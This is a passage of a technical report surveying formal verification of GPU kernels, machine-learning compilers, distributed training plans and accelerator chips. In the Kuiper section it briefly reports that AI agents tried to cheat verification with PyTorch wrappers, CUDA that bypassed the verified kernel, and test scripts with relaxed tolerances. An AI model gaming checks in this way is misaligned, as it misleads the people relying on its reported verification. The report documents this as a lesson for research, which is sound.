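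Suppose one thread fetches two tiles of 16,384 bytes each. For each tile in turn, it adds the tile's size to the barrier's count of pending bytes and then starts the copy. If it adds the second tile's size while the first copy is still running, the count goes from 16,384 to 32,768, back to 16,384 and then to 0, and the barrier opens with both tiles in place. But if the first copy finishes before the second tile's size is added, the count goes from 16,384 to 0 and the barrier opens before the second tile has arrived. The multiplication then reads old data. Adding all 32,768 bytes to the count before starting either copy removes the fault. A proof has to cover every order of events that the hardware allows.

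### A partly documented machine

A proof also needs a definition of what each instruction does. NVIDIA publishes one for PTX, an assembly language that most GPU compilers produce. NVIDIA's compiler then translates PTX into SASS, the language the chip runs, which NVIDIA doesn't fully document. The main kernel verifiers therefore check only PTX or source code, and their results depend on NVIDIA's compiler and the chip working correctly.

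PTX has a memory model, a set of rules for which values a read may return. *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (Lustig, Sahasrabuddhe and Giroux, 2019) gave the first formal analysis of it. The rules are weak, so if one thread writes some data and then sets a flag, another thread may see the flag and still read the old data unless the program explicitly orders these operations. Unlike some other GPU memory models, the PTX model doesn't require programs to be free of data races, which makes its rules more complicated.

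*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) defines PTX's rules in Lean, including those for weak ordering and asynchronous copies. Where NVIDIA's documents were ambiguous, the paper uses the reading that allows more behaviors, so a misreading is more likely to block a valid proof than to let a false one through.

Koska and colleagues still had to assume that a kernel never does anything undefined, such as reading a misaligned address. One of their examples shows why this is hard to prove. A thread reads x, makes a bad access if x is 1, and then writes to y. Another thread sets x to 1 only after it reads the new value of y. The program is safe if each thread's instructions run in order, but the compiler may move the write to y ahead of the read of x, and then the bad access can happen. They had no precise account of which reorderings NVIDIA's compiler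 may make.

### Specifying floating-point results

Even a kernel with perfect synchronization rarely produces the same bits as its reference. Kernels often add numbers in a different order because they split long sums among many threads, and in floating-point arithmetic the order can change the result. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so near 10⁸ neighboring numbers are 8 apart, and adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸. As a result, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1.

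Numerical analysis has a standard bound on the damage. If a program adds n numbers in any order, then

```
|computed - exact|  <=  (n-1)u / (1 - (n-1)u)  *  (|x1| + ... + |xn|)
```

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers, and (n−1)u must be below 1. The factor n−1 appears because each number passes through at most n−1 additions, and each addition can introduce a relative error of up to u. If the threads add numbers in pairs, then pairs of pairs and so on, each number passes through only about log₂ n additions, and that number replaces n−1. In the example above, n is 3 and the absolute values add up to about 2 × 10⁸, so the bound is about 24, while the computed result of 0 is off by 1.

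An engineer can choose among three kinds of specification:

| Specification | What it lets through | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Same bits as the reference | Kernels that round exactly as the reference does, including any mistake in the reference | Almost every kernel that reorders a sum |
| Equal over the real numbers | Any reordering, any loss of precision, and overflow | Wrong formulas, wrong indices and missing terms |
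| Within an error bound | Any fault whose effect is smaller than the bound | Correct kernels with larger rounding errors |

Requiring the same bits works for operations that don't accumulate anything, such as copying numbers or finding the largest one. For sums and matrix products, most recent tools treat values as real numbers, so they can miss serious bugs caused by overflow or limited precision. For example, the simple version of softmax computes e^x directly, and e^89 is larger than the largest 32-bit floating-point number, so an input of 89 makes the program divide infinity by infinity and return "not a number". Production kernels avoid this by first subtracting the largest input from every input. The two versions are equal over the real numbers, so a proof of equality doesn't distinguish the safe one from the unsafe one. A real-number specification would also have missed the mismatch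 between 16-bit and 32-bit probabilities that made Anthropic's serving code drop the most likely token, since it treats both formats as exact.

An error bound avoids these problems but is hard to set. For two vectors of 2²⁰ random numbers between 0 and 1, the sum of the entry-by-entry products is about 262,000. Even if the products are exact, the error bound is about 17,500 for adding them one after another and about 0.3 for adding them in pairs. A specification loose enough to allow the first method would also accept a kernel that skipped 60,000 of the roughly one million products. Driscoll and colleagues reject worst-case bounds because the worst inputs are contrived and the resulting error is too large to be informative.

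### Faults in KernelBench's tests

KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that researchers use to measure how well AI models write fast kernels, shows what can go wrong when the tolerance is badly chosen. Its Level 1 consists of 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. KernelBench accepts a kernel if the outputs match those of a PyTorch reference to within 10⁻⁴, as both an absolute and a relative tolerance. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, audited these tests and found that they accept wrong kernels and reject correct ones.

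Softmax was the worst case. The test uses a single random matrix with 393,216 columns, and because the weights in each row add up to 1, a typical output is about 0.0000025, far below the tolerance. KernelBench accepted a kernel with a missing barrier, one that skipped half of the outputs, one that stored every value a place too far to the right, and one that returned only zeros.

More random inputs of the same kind wouldn't help. With inputs between 0 and 1, no output can exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007, so an output of all zeros is always within the tolerance. One could formally prove that the all-zero kernel meets this specification. Removing the absolute tolerance would fix this case, but other kernels would then fail where the correct answer is close to zero.

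The tests also rejected a textbook loop that multiplies a matrix by a vector, because its largest difference from PyTorch was 53.5. Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as "of order one", but their figures fit much larger outputs. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as in the softmax test, each sum of 2²⁰ terms is about 262,000. The tolerance is then about 26, and a difference of 53.5 is an error of 0.02 percent. Kahan summation, which carries the rounding error of each addition into the next, reduced the difference to about 0.03, the gap between neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 262,144.

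Five AI-written matrix multiplications failed for another reason. By default, Triton, the language they were written in, rounds each 32-bit input from 23 binary digits after the point to 10, which makes the multiplication much faster. All five passed when run at full precision. Neither setting is a bug, so someone has to decide which one the specification allows.

### GPUVerify and the two-thread reduction

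Many earlier tools avoided floating-point arithmetic by checking only for races and similar faults. GPUVerify, which Donaldson and others presented in 2012, relies on the fact that a race needs only two threads. It picks two different threads with unknown numbers i and j and builds an ordinary sequential program from the kernel:

1. Run thread i up to the next barrier and record every address it reads or writes.
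2. Run thread j up to the same barrier.
3. Check that neither thread wrote to an address that the other one used.
4. Repeat for the code after the barrier.

Since i and j can be any two threads, one proof covers all 523,776 pairs in a block of 1,024 threads. If no two threads conflict between barriers, every execution order gives the same result, so an existing verifier for sequential code can complete the proof.

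The other 1,022 threads may also write to shared memory, so GPUVerify treats what a thread reads from it as an unknown value. A more precise version assumes that both threads read the same unknown value. Neither version tracks the actual values in shared memory, so GPUVerify can't show that a kernel computes the right result. It can also report a false race when an address depends on a stored value.

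Newer hardware further limited the method. According to Driscoll and colleagues, cutting the program at each barrier is sound only if the barrier stops the whole block. Fast matrix kernels depend on instructions for tensor cores, the units that multiply small matrices, and these instructions may synchronize only one warp within the block.

### Comparing an optimized kernel with a simple one

Driscoll's team, from Stanford and Microsoft Research, built a tool that also checks the result. Volta takes a simple kernel and an optimized one, both compiled to PTX, and decides whether they compute the same function over the real numbers. It runs each kernel once with symbols in place of the input numbers, and records memory accesses on the way to detect races. For the four-thread softmax, the first output of the simple kernel is

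```
e^x0 / (e^x0 + e^x1 + e^x2 + e^x3)
```

FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for computing attention, calculates softmax with a running maximum, which gives a longer expression than the ordinary softmax formula. Volta rewrites both expressions into a standard form and compares them.

One run is enough because of a theorem that the team proved in the proof assistant Agda. If the run finds no race and no deadlock, every other order of the threads leads to the same expressions. The comparison depends on another theorem, about equations of the form

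```
p1(x)*e^h1(x) + p2(x)*e^h2(x) + ... + pm(x)*e^hm(x) = 0
```

where every p and h is a polynomial and no two exponents differ only by a constant. Such an equation holds for all x only if every p is zero. Roughly, the exponentials grow at different rates, so they can't cancel one another. Volta can therefore group the terms by exponent and check that each group adds up to nothing.

Volta's method is complete for kernels whose thread count, tensor sizes, memory addresses and branches don't depend on the input data, and whose threads synchronize only at blocking barriers. This means Volta can detect when two such kernels differ over the real numbers. The completeness proof covers outputs built from polynomials and exponentials, but not maximums or nested exponentials, which Volta also handles.

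The results include kernels written by people, by AI models and by a compiler:

- **Sums.** An NVIDIA tutorial presents seven increasingly fast versions. Volta proved the first four correct and found races in the last three, which assume that the threads of a warp move in step. NVIDIA has since withdrawn that guarantee.
- **Matrix multiplication.** Volta proved seven versions from another tutorial, whose fastest code reaches 95 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's own library. Each took about two minutes.
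- **Attention.** Three FlashAttention kernels took under three minutes each. The SMT solver Z3 gave up on a single output of each.
- **Convolution.** An AI-written kernel that runs 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch took 46 seconds. While checking it, the team found that 64 threads can read a 48-element array on current GPUs without an error, because the extra reads return zero. Volta rejects such code, since future hardware may behave differently.

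Volta examines one block of each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way. If a kernel multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 64 × 64 tiles, Volta examines one of the 4,096 output tiles. It doesn't support asynchronous copies, square roots or the top-k selection that mixture-of-experts models use to send each token to a few of their subnetworks.

### Annotating kernels that AI has written

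*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) starts from AI-written code in CUDA, the C++ dialect for NVIDIA's GPUs. An agent adds annotations for VerCors, an automated verifier that uses permissions to control memory access. Each memory location has a total permission of 1. A thread needs all of it to write to the location, and any fraction of it to read. If 1,000 threads each hold a thousandth, all of them can read and none can write, so they can't race.

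Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a kernel for each of the 100 Level 1 tasks. ProofWright proved that 74 of the kernels were free of races and illegal memory accesses, taking about three minutes each on average. Another 17 failed because the solver behind VerCors was unstable. In one case, a correct kernel failed until the team either removed two terms from a sum or limited which facts the solver could use. For the remaining nine, the agent couldn't find the right permissions or VerCors didn't support the code. The agent verified only 13 kernels when it had just the manual and a set of solved examples, and reached 74 once it could also keep notes on what had worked in earlier proofs.

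The proofs have assumptions that are easy to miss. The agent often assumes a fixed number of threads per block, such as 256, and the proof then doesn't cover a launch with 128. The team also ran basic checks to rule out assumptions that can never hold, because those would let any kernel pass.

ProofWright proved the full result for only 14 kernels, all simple operations in which each thread computes one output. For these, a program translates the PyTorch reference into Rocq, the agent proves the translated reference equal to another formula, and an AI model turns that formula into a VerCors annotation. No tool checks this last translation, so the researchers checked it by hand.

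The paper's example shows how easily an error can get into an annotation. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, equals (x + |x|)/2. The printed annotation and kernel both use x + |x|/2, which gives 3 when x is 2. Because the kernel matches its annotation, VerCors would not detect the error. The missing parentheses may be only a typo in the printed version.

### Writing the kernel and the proof together

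Kuiper, which Martínez and Sorensen helped create, is a framework for writing kernels in the verification language F*. A matrix's type includes its dimensions and its layout in memory. For each kernel, the programmer specifies which memory it may read and write, and what the output will contain. After F* checks all this, another program translates the kernel into CUDA. The proof does not affect how fast the CUDA code runs.

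AI agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, wrote almost all of the verified solutions to the 100 Level 1 tasks. An agent wrote a kernel, ran KernelBench's tests on it, and began the more expensive proof only after the kernel had passed. One of the researchers planned the work and reviewed every solution. Much of the effort went into parts that several kernels share. For example, after the agents had built the kernel for mean squared error, which averages squared differences, three similar kernels took about 60 lines each.

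Most of the specifications require only that the output approximate the right real-number formula, with no limit on the error. The paper lists 14 tasks with an exact specification in its text but marks 22 in its table. Even the loose specification rules out a kernel that computes softmax correctly except when the input contains a secret value, which tests can't rule out.

Early on, the agents also tried to cheat by submitting wrappers that called PyTorch's own code, CUDA that bypassed the verified kernel, and test scripts with relaxed tolerances. The researchers banned these tricks in writing and searched every solution for commands that skip a proof. The framework itself still assumes, without proof, a few statements about which parts of the GPU can see which memory, and the claim that all 100 kernels are verified depends on those statements.

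Kuiper's 100 and ProofWright's 14 are not directly comparable as measures of capability, because ProofWright has to work with whatever kernel it receives, while Kuiper's agents could choose a kernel that was easy to prove. Kuiper's agents also used newer models and had a person to help when they got stuck.

### Production kernels

Level 1 tasks are much simpler than the kernels that account for most of an AI lab's computing bill. One of the tasks is basic attention, whereas a production attention kernel may find its keys and values through a block table, fetch the next tile while it multiplies the current one, and work with 8-bit numbers.

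The closest work to such kernels is SentryWard, the tool that Wu and colleagues built. It first proves that the barriers impose the same order of events in every run. It then checks that this order separates all conflicting memory accesses, including those of asynchronous copies, and compares the output with a PyTorch reference over the real numbers. The team tried it on 189 configurations of kernels from 12 libraries and compilers:

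| Outcome | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Verified | 105 |
| Flagged for a possible fault | 64 |
| Unsupported, because branches depend on the data | 17 |
| Different from the reference on some inputs | 2 |
| Ran out of time or memory | 1 |

Developers confirmed and fixed problems in FlashMLA, FlashInfer, vLLM and NVIDIA's CUTLASS. SentryWard verified only 2 of FlashAttention's 21 configurations and flagged 16. A flagged kernel can still give correct answers. In one CUTLASS kernel, the source code lacked a wait that NVIDIA's compiler was already adding, so the fix left the compiled program unchanged. Without the fix, the kernel was correct only as long as the compiler kept adding the wait.

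For a lab with tuned kernels, a tool like SentryWard is probably the easiest way to start. Successful checks took a median of 15 seconds, and nobody had to write annotations. But each proof covers only one set of tensor sizes. SentryWard also assumes that every write is immediately visible to all threads, so it can't find faults caused by weak memory ordering.

Koska and colleagues do cover weak ordering and data-dependent branches, but their proofs are much longer. Their mixture-of-experts example, which sends each token to one of two subnetworks, has 120 PTX instructions and took 5,722 lines of Lean. A matrix multiplication with asynchronous copies has 98 instructions and took 16,973 lines, or 173 per instruction. AI models helped to write these proofs. The kernels are handwritten and simple, and code from an optimizing compiler would be harder to verify. The proofs also don't show that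 a kernel ever finishes. So neither approach can yet verify a production mixture-of-experts layer, which has many subnetworks and data-dependent routing.

### Speed

Kuiper's solutions to the KernelBench tasks are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA, because the agents prioritized correctness and often ran several simple kernels where an expert would write one. The framework itself seems capable of producing faster code, since Martínez and Sorensen report that some of its matrix multiplications compete with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library. Volta and SentryWard check kernels that people, compilers or AI models have already optimized, so verification does not slow the kernels down.

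A proof can make a kernel faster by showing that a synchronization step is unnecessary. Programmers often add barriers to be safe, and removing one is risky when only tests can show whether it was needed. Wu and colleagues removed synchronization steps one at a time from 95 kernels and kept each change that passed SentryWard's checks for races and similar faults. They could remove steps from 83 of the kernels. The median reduction in running time for those kernels was 1 percent, and the largest was 15 percent. Because SentryWard checks one configuration at a time, a lab that changes its tensor sizes would have to run the checks again before using the faster version.

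## Verifying machine-learning compilers and distributed training

A verified GPU kernel still gives the wrong answer if it receives the wrong numbers. Before the kernels run, a compiler rewrites the operations in the model's source code to make them faster, and a training framework divides them among thousands of chips. A fault in either can corrupt the result without causing a crash. Researchers can now prove many of a compiler's rewrite rules correct, and can check the training plan of a 671-billion-parameter model in nine hours. But no production machine-learning compiler has an end-to-end proof of correctness.

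### From source code to thousands of chips

Engineers write a model in PyTorch or JAX as Python functions on tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. A tensor's rank is its number of dimensions, so a vector has rank 1 and a matrix has rank 2. The framework traces the functions and records their operations as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each edge is a tensor that one operation passes to another.

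XLA, Google's compiler for its TPU chips, translates this graph into two intermediate languages in turn. The first, HLO, describes operations on whole tensors. At this level XLA simplifies the algebra, chooses memory layouts and fuses neighboring operations so that their intermediate results stay on the chip. The second, LLO, describes the chip's arithmetic units, loops over small tiles and copies between memories. XLA then turns LLO into machine instructions. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) examined about 200,000 production graphs at Google. More than 40 percent had over 10,000 nodes, even counting each fused group as one.

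A large training run also has to divide the graph among many chips. Data parallelism gives different examples to different groups of chips, tensor parallelism splits individual matrices, and pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different groups. Most large runs combine these, and the framework adds a communication step wherever one chip needs another's results.

### A matrix product on two devices

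Suppose a layer multiplies X by W:

```
X = | 1 2 |     W = | 5 6 |     X*W = | 19 22 |
    | 3 4 |         | 7 8 |           | 43 50 |
```

To split the work, device 0 takes the first column of X and the first row of W, and device 1 takes the rest:

```
device 0:   | 1 | * | 5 6 |  =  |  5  6 |
            | 3 |               | 15 18 |

device 1:   | 2 | * | 7 8 |  =  | 14 16 |
            | 4 |               | 28 32 |
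```

The correct result is the sum of the two partial results. An all-reduce is the communication step that adds them and gives every device the total. If the program leaves it out, device 0 continues with 5 instead of 19. The program doesn't crash, because each partial result has the same shape as the full product. An all-reduce over the wrong devices also raises no error. If four GPUs form two pairs that work on different examples, adding the results of all four mixes unrelated examples.

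In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of three training systems for bugs in how they parallelize a model, and found 26 in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. Of these, 53 involved an operation or tensor that the system had split or transformed incorrectly, and 26 involved communication, with some overlap.

Testing often misses these bugs. Splitting a sum changes its rounding, so a parallel run never exactly matches a single-device run, and an engineer can mistake a missing all-reduce for numerical noise. No single device can run the largest models for comparison, and a smaller test may not trigger the fault. Developers and users needed months of discussion to find one error in how Megatron-LM scaled the loss.

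### Quiet faults in the compiler

XLA also caused the approximate top-k fault in Anthropic's postmortem, and Google has found many other XLA faults in its own searches. One XLA rewrite computes the running totals of a constant by multiplying it by 1, 2, 3 and so on. A test program converted the constant 1.75 to an integer and back to floating point, which dropped the fraction, so the totals should have been 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rewrite compared only the first and last number types, ignored the integer in between, and gave 1.75, 3.5 and so on. In another case, XLA compared positions as 8-bit integers, which wrap around after 256 values, so a write to position 5 of an array also overwrote position 261.

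Such faults reach users. After one compiler update, a customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100. Google's automated tests had flagged the fault a few days earlier, but the team hadn't yet released a fix.

Google responded with more testing of XLA, which already had nearly 200,000 test cases. The company's tuning system, which tries many tile sizes on real workloads to find faster code, now also compares the outputs from different tile sizes. AI agents read the compiler's source, write programs that might break it and draft repairs for people to review. Cano and colleagues report 142 fixed bugs and another 103 fixes under review. These results are strong evidence that testing finds serious faults, but they do not show how many remain.

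### Proving rewrite rules for every size

A proof can establish that a single rewrite rule is correct. XLA's algebraic simplifier contains hundreds of these rules. Each replaces part of the graph with a faster version that should compute the same result, usually for tensors of any rank and size. XLA's developers rely on unit tests for these rules, but a rule can pass every test at one rank and fail at another.

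Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, give an example that compares two ways of shrinking a tensor. One keeps the first half of each dimension, and the other keeps every second element. Both then set to zero all entries whose indices are all at least 1. For a vector of four elements, the results agree:

```
[a b c d]  ->  first half     [a b]  ->  [a 0]
[a b c d]  ->  every second   [a c]  ->  [a 0]
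```

For a 4 × 4 matrix Y they don't, because the zeros no longer cover everything that differs:

```
first half:     | Y00 Y01 |        every second:   | Y00 Y02 |
                | Y10  0  |                        | Y20  0  |
```

A tool can't check a rule at every rank, because there are infinitely many. TensorRight groups the dimensions that a rule treats alike and calculates the highest rank it needs to check for each group. If the rule holds up to those ranks, a theorem guarantees that it holds for all higher ones. The SMT solver Z3 then checks the remaining cases, with the size of each dimension left as an unknown integer.

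Arora and colleagues tried to verify 175 rules from XLA's simplifier. They could express 121 in TensorRight's language and proved 115, or 66 percent of the total, most of them in under a second. The best earlier automatic tool could express only 18, and it worked with fixed tensor sizes.

A proof can also let a compiler optimize more aggressively. One XLA rule merges a padding step into the convolution that follows, but only in simple cases. A code comment about the general case reads, "we cowardly refuse to think about it." TensorRight proved a version of the rule that covers the general case.

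The proofs don't cover operations that depend on a tensor's memory layout, such as reshape, which are common in real models. They also apply to a version of each rule written in TensorRight's language, so XLA's C++ code could still contain a bug. The running-total bug would show up only if that version represented the conversion to an integer.

Proving every rewrite rule would probably also leave most of XLA's faults in place. Of the defects that Google's fuzzing campaigns found and fixed, 25 percent were in HLO simplifiers and rewrites. Another 43 percent were in the code that maps operations onto registers and tiles, 14 percent in the handling of number formats, 10 percent in support for a specialized part of the chip, and 8 percent in the compilation of custom kernels. These shares depend partly on where the agents looked.

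### Proving that a training plan matches the model

Lu and colleagues avoid the compiler. Their tool, also called TrainVerify, takes the single-device model as the specification. It checks that the execution plan, which lists what every GPU computes and sends during one training step, gives the same result as that model over the real numbers. The plan includes the backward pass that calculates gradients and the update of the model's weights.

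For the matrix product above, TrainVerify would replace the numbers with symbols and compare the top-left entries:

```
single device:          r = x00*w00 + x01*w10
device 0:               p = x00*w00
device 1:               q = x01*w10
with the all-reduce:    r = p + q     always true
without it:             r = p         false if x01 = w10 = 1
```

TrainVerify needs information showing that p and q are parts of a sum rather than, say, neighboring columns. The training framework records this when it splits a tensor, and Lu and colleagues call the record the tensor's lineage.

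A whole model would produce formulas far too long for a solver, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into stages wherever lineage connects them. If all corresponding stages give equal outputs for equal inputs, so do the full graphs. TrainVerify can check many stages at the same time.

One stage may still contain millions of numbers, so TrainVerify shrinks the tensors. In a matrix product, every output entry applies the same formula to a different row and column, and moving one entry along shifts the inputs by a fixed step. Two functions of this kind that agree at positions 0 and 1 of each dimension must use the same formula and the same steps, so they agree everywhere. Lu and colleagues proved that checking the small version is therefore enough. The dimension that the product sums over must keep at least two elements, or there would be no addition to check. If eight GPUs split a dimension of 16,384,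 the smaller dimension must still be divisible by eight. Checking time therefore depends on the number of layers and devices and hardly at all on the size of the matrices.

On a single 32-core server with 1.34 terabytes of memory, the checks took this long:

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 70B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
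| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 8,192 GPUs cost about $393,000 a day, so the price of the check is negligible if it prevents even an hour of wasted training.

Lu and colleagues also used a small plan to recreate 14 real bugs from the three training systems, and TrainVerify caught each within a minute. It found new faults in nnScaler as well. In one, a plan split a sequence among GPUs without splitting the table that encodes each token's position. With eight tokens on two GPUs, the last four would get positions 0 to 3 instead of 4 to 7.

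### What the plan check leaves out

TrainVerify assumes that every kernel computes its formula and that the communication library delivers the right data. It doesn't cover the buffers that hold gradients, so it would miss a program that updated only some of them. Each check applies only to one plan, with fixed tensor shapes and a fixed number of GPUs. A system that changes either during a run needs a check for each plan it might use.

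TrainVerify uses real numbers, so rounding noise can't mask a missing all-reduce, but like Volta and SentryWard it misses rounding faults. For example, some programs round a number to 16 bits and subtract the result from the original to keep the rounding error for later. Google found that XLA skipped the rounding inside a fused kernel, so the difference was always zero. Zero is the correct answer over the real numbers, so a proof of equality would accept the faulty code.

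nnScaler calculates the gradient's overall size outside its graph, so Lu and colleagues had to add equivalent logic to the plan by hand, and the check covers that logic instead of the code that runs. DeepSeek-V3 by design limits which machines a token can reach, and TrainVerify lets the user replace this approximation with the exact version before comparing the two graphs. Both graphs come from nnScaler, so an error in how it traces a model could appear in both and go undetected.

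Adoption of TrainVerify depends mostly on the training framework. The tool needs a graph with lineage, which nnScaler can supply. Megatron-LM expresses parallelism directly in code, so someone would first have to extract the graph and annotate how the program splits each tensor.

Other tools are designed to work with more of the software that labs already use. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) describes Scalify, which compares single-device and distributed graphs using e-graphs, data structures that store many equivalent forms of an expression at once. Scalify applies rewrite rules until it shows that the two graphs are equivalent or runs out of rules. It reuses its work on repeated layers, whereas TrainVerify checks each layer separately because they may differ. When the graphs don't match, Scalify identifies the line of source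 code responsible.

Tools of this kind depend on having the right rules, because a correct plan will fail the check if no rule connects it to the model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) tries to find the missing rules during the check. It compares implementations of the same model in two frameworks, which may differ in more than how they divide the work. A lab has this problem when it trains a model in one framework and serves it in another.

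### Deriving fast code in a proof assistant

TrainVerify and Scalify check a graph that other software has produced. In *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization* (Liu, 2026), the programmer instead derives the fast program inside the proof assistant Rocq. The programmer writes a tensor computation in a small language called ATL, then applies rewrites one at a time, such as swapping two loops or processing a matrix in tiles. Every rewrite is a theorem, so the final program comes with a proof that it equals the original. Another proof covers the translation from ATL to loops in C.

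The translation was harder to prove correct than it looked, because trimming a tensor could make it write outside the array. Tiling often produces a tensor that is slightly too large, which the program then trims. If a program generates five elements and drops the first two, the straightforward translation writes element i to position i − 2, so its first two writes go to positions −2 and −1. The rewrites happened to produce only safe cases, but the language did not guarantee this. Liu added a type system that accepts a trim only when the discarded elements are padding.

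The resulting code is fast. A tiled image blur took 1.24 milliseconds, compared with 1.13 for Halide, an established language for such programs, and an untiled version was slightly faster than Halide's. On sparse tensors, which consist mostly of zeros, the code usually ran about as fast as code from the specialized compiler TACO, though it ran at 0.78 times TACO's speed for one storage format and 1.6 times for another.

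These tests ran on ordinary processors, not on AI chips. ATL also treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, and the proof covers compilation only as far as C. Liu compiled the C with clang, an unverified compiler, using a setting that lets it reorder floating-point arithmetic. The thesis includes a formal account of CuTe, the notation NVIDIA's libraries use to describe how a tensor is laid out in memory, so parts of the work apply to GPU code. But to use ATL on an existing PyTorch model, a lab would have to translate the model by hand and choose the sequence of rewrites, which took eleven steps for one simple convolution. According to Liu's page *Verified Scheduling*, Liu now works on XLA's TPU compiler at Google.

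### Why machine learning has no CompCert

CompCert comes with a proof that every program it compiles behaves as its C source does. Proving this required precise definitions of C, the processor's instructions and every language in between, plus a proof for each step of the translation. This was feasible because the C standard changes only every few years.

The languages inside a machine-learning compiler lack this stability. They change as new chips add instructions and number formats and new models add operations. In a compiler with 50 passes, one new operation can add 50 cases to prove, and a change in how the language treats rounding could require many existing cases to be proved again. Lu and colleagues cite this turnover as one reason not to verify the whole training stack, along with the stack's size and its dependence on vendors' closed code.

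Much of the necessary specification doesn't exist either. Arora and colleagues believe that theirs was the first formal definition of a sizable part of a production tensor language, and it appeared only in 2025. Some of XLA's passes rely on undocumented assumptions about each other. Cano and colleagues found that AI agents working on the compiler fail mainly on such assumptions, and they recommend turning them into assertions that a program can check. Proof engineers would also need to know these assumptions before they could start.

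CompCert's theorem wouldn't suit machine-learning compilers even if their languages were stable and completely defined. XLA's default policy keeps intermediate results in 32 bits even where the program asks for 16, which is why the rounding in the earlier example disappeared. A proof that the compiled program gives exactly the same numbers as the source would fail for optimizations that users want. The specification would therefore need an error bound, which raises the same difficulties as for GPU kernels. Starting from CompCert itself wouldn't help much, because, as Liu points out, C is too low-level to express tensor optimizations.

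Checking each output of the compiler is more practical than proving the compiler correct. TrainVerify does this for training plans, and it will work with new versions of nnScaler as long as they still produce a graph with lineage. New operations still need definitions, but Lu and colleagues defined 40 operations in 32 hours of work. A comparable check on XLA's machine code would need a formal model of the TPU. The verified pipeline planned for Amazon's Trainium chips, which the next section covers, also needs a formal model of its chip.

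## Verifying accelerator chips and their firmware

Chip companies adopted formal tools long before most software companies did, mainly because faults in silicon are so expensive. A software company can often ship a patch within hours, but a chip company may need a respin, which means correcting the design, paying for new manufacturing masks and waiting months for the new chips. According to SiliconANGLE's *Architect Labs nabs $24M to speed up chip design projects with AI* (2026), designing a chip costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Software can sometimes work around a fault, but Axiomise (2026), which sells formal verification to chip companies, warns that such fixes can slow the chip drastically.

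The well-known division bug in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million in the 1990s. Wang and Zhu write in *Formal Verification on Deep Learning Instructions of GPU* that designers have since checked floating-point units with extra care, and that AMD and Intel have used theorem proving to verify division and other operations.

Chips are also easier to describe precisely. Engineers write a design at register-transfer level (RTL), as a set of registers and the logic that updates them on every tick of a clock. For example, a queue with room for eight entries needs a register that counts how many are in use. In simplified notation:

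```
on each clock tick:
    if push and not pop:   used = used + 1
    if pop and not push:   used = used - 1
```

Suppose a four-bit counter, `used`, tracks the number of entries in an eight-entry hardware queue. It can hold 0 to 15, and 15 + 1 is defined to give 0. The design has no pointers, memory allocation or exceptions. If an engineer uses a model checker to test whether `used` can exceed 8, the tool will return a counterexample with nine pushes in a row. The counter stays within 8 once the engineer adds two assumptions, that nothing pushes to a full queue and that nothing pops from an empty one. Without the second assumption, a pop from an empty queue would wrap `used` from 0 to 15.

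Engineers also use equivalence checking to confirm that the logic gates match the RTL. According to Wang and Zhu, this has been a standard step in chip design for decades.

### Survey figures from Siemens

The main source of data on the industry is a regular survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group. Siemens sells formal verification tools, so it benefits when chip companies worry about bugs. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* covers 604 people, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs, which are chips that users can reconfigure after purchase. Verification, including simulation and testing, takes about half of project time, and most projects are late.

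In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5 percent of respondents on custom-chip projects reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, compared with 14.4 percent in 2024. If all 320 of these respondents answered the question, that is 16 people. The 2020 round implied a success rate of 32 percent, but in 2024 Siemens changed how it recruits participants, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating the earlier results as equivalent.

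Siemens's public summaries of the 2026 study give no figure for formal adoption. In an earlier round, engineers used formal property checking on 35 percent of designs, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. They used automatic formal checks, which look for standard faults without a handwritten property, on 32 percent. Siemens's *Part 11*, about the 2012 round, gives a combined figure of about 32 percent for the two methods, up from 19 percent for formal verification in 2007. The 2007 figure may include people who used only equivalence checking, so the real growth was probably larger.

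Formal tools have evidently not been enough to get most chips right the first time, partly because they cover only some causes of respins. Logic errors remain a major cause, but survey respondents also blamed firmware, power, clocking and timing. Siemens says the survey doesn't identify a single cause for the fall in first-silicon success.

### Where the tools stop

Testing every input is impractical even for a small arithmetic unit. A unit with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. AI chips depend on dot-product units, which multiply several pairs of numbers and add up the results. A unit that takes 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and a 32-bit running total has 288 input bits.

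An equivalence checker uses a solver to check whether any input makes two designs produce different outputs. If the designs compute the same intermediate results, the solver can prove those equal first, then use those equalities to prove that the outputs match. Two multipliers with different internal structures may share very few intermediate results, and the solving time can then grow exponentially with the number of bits.

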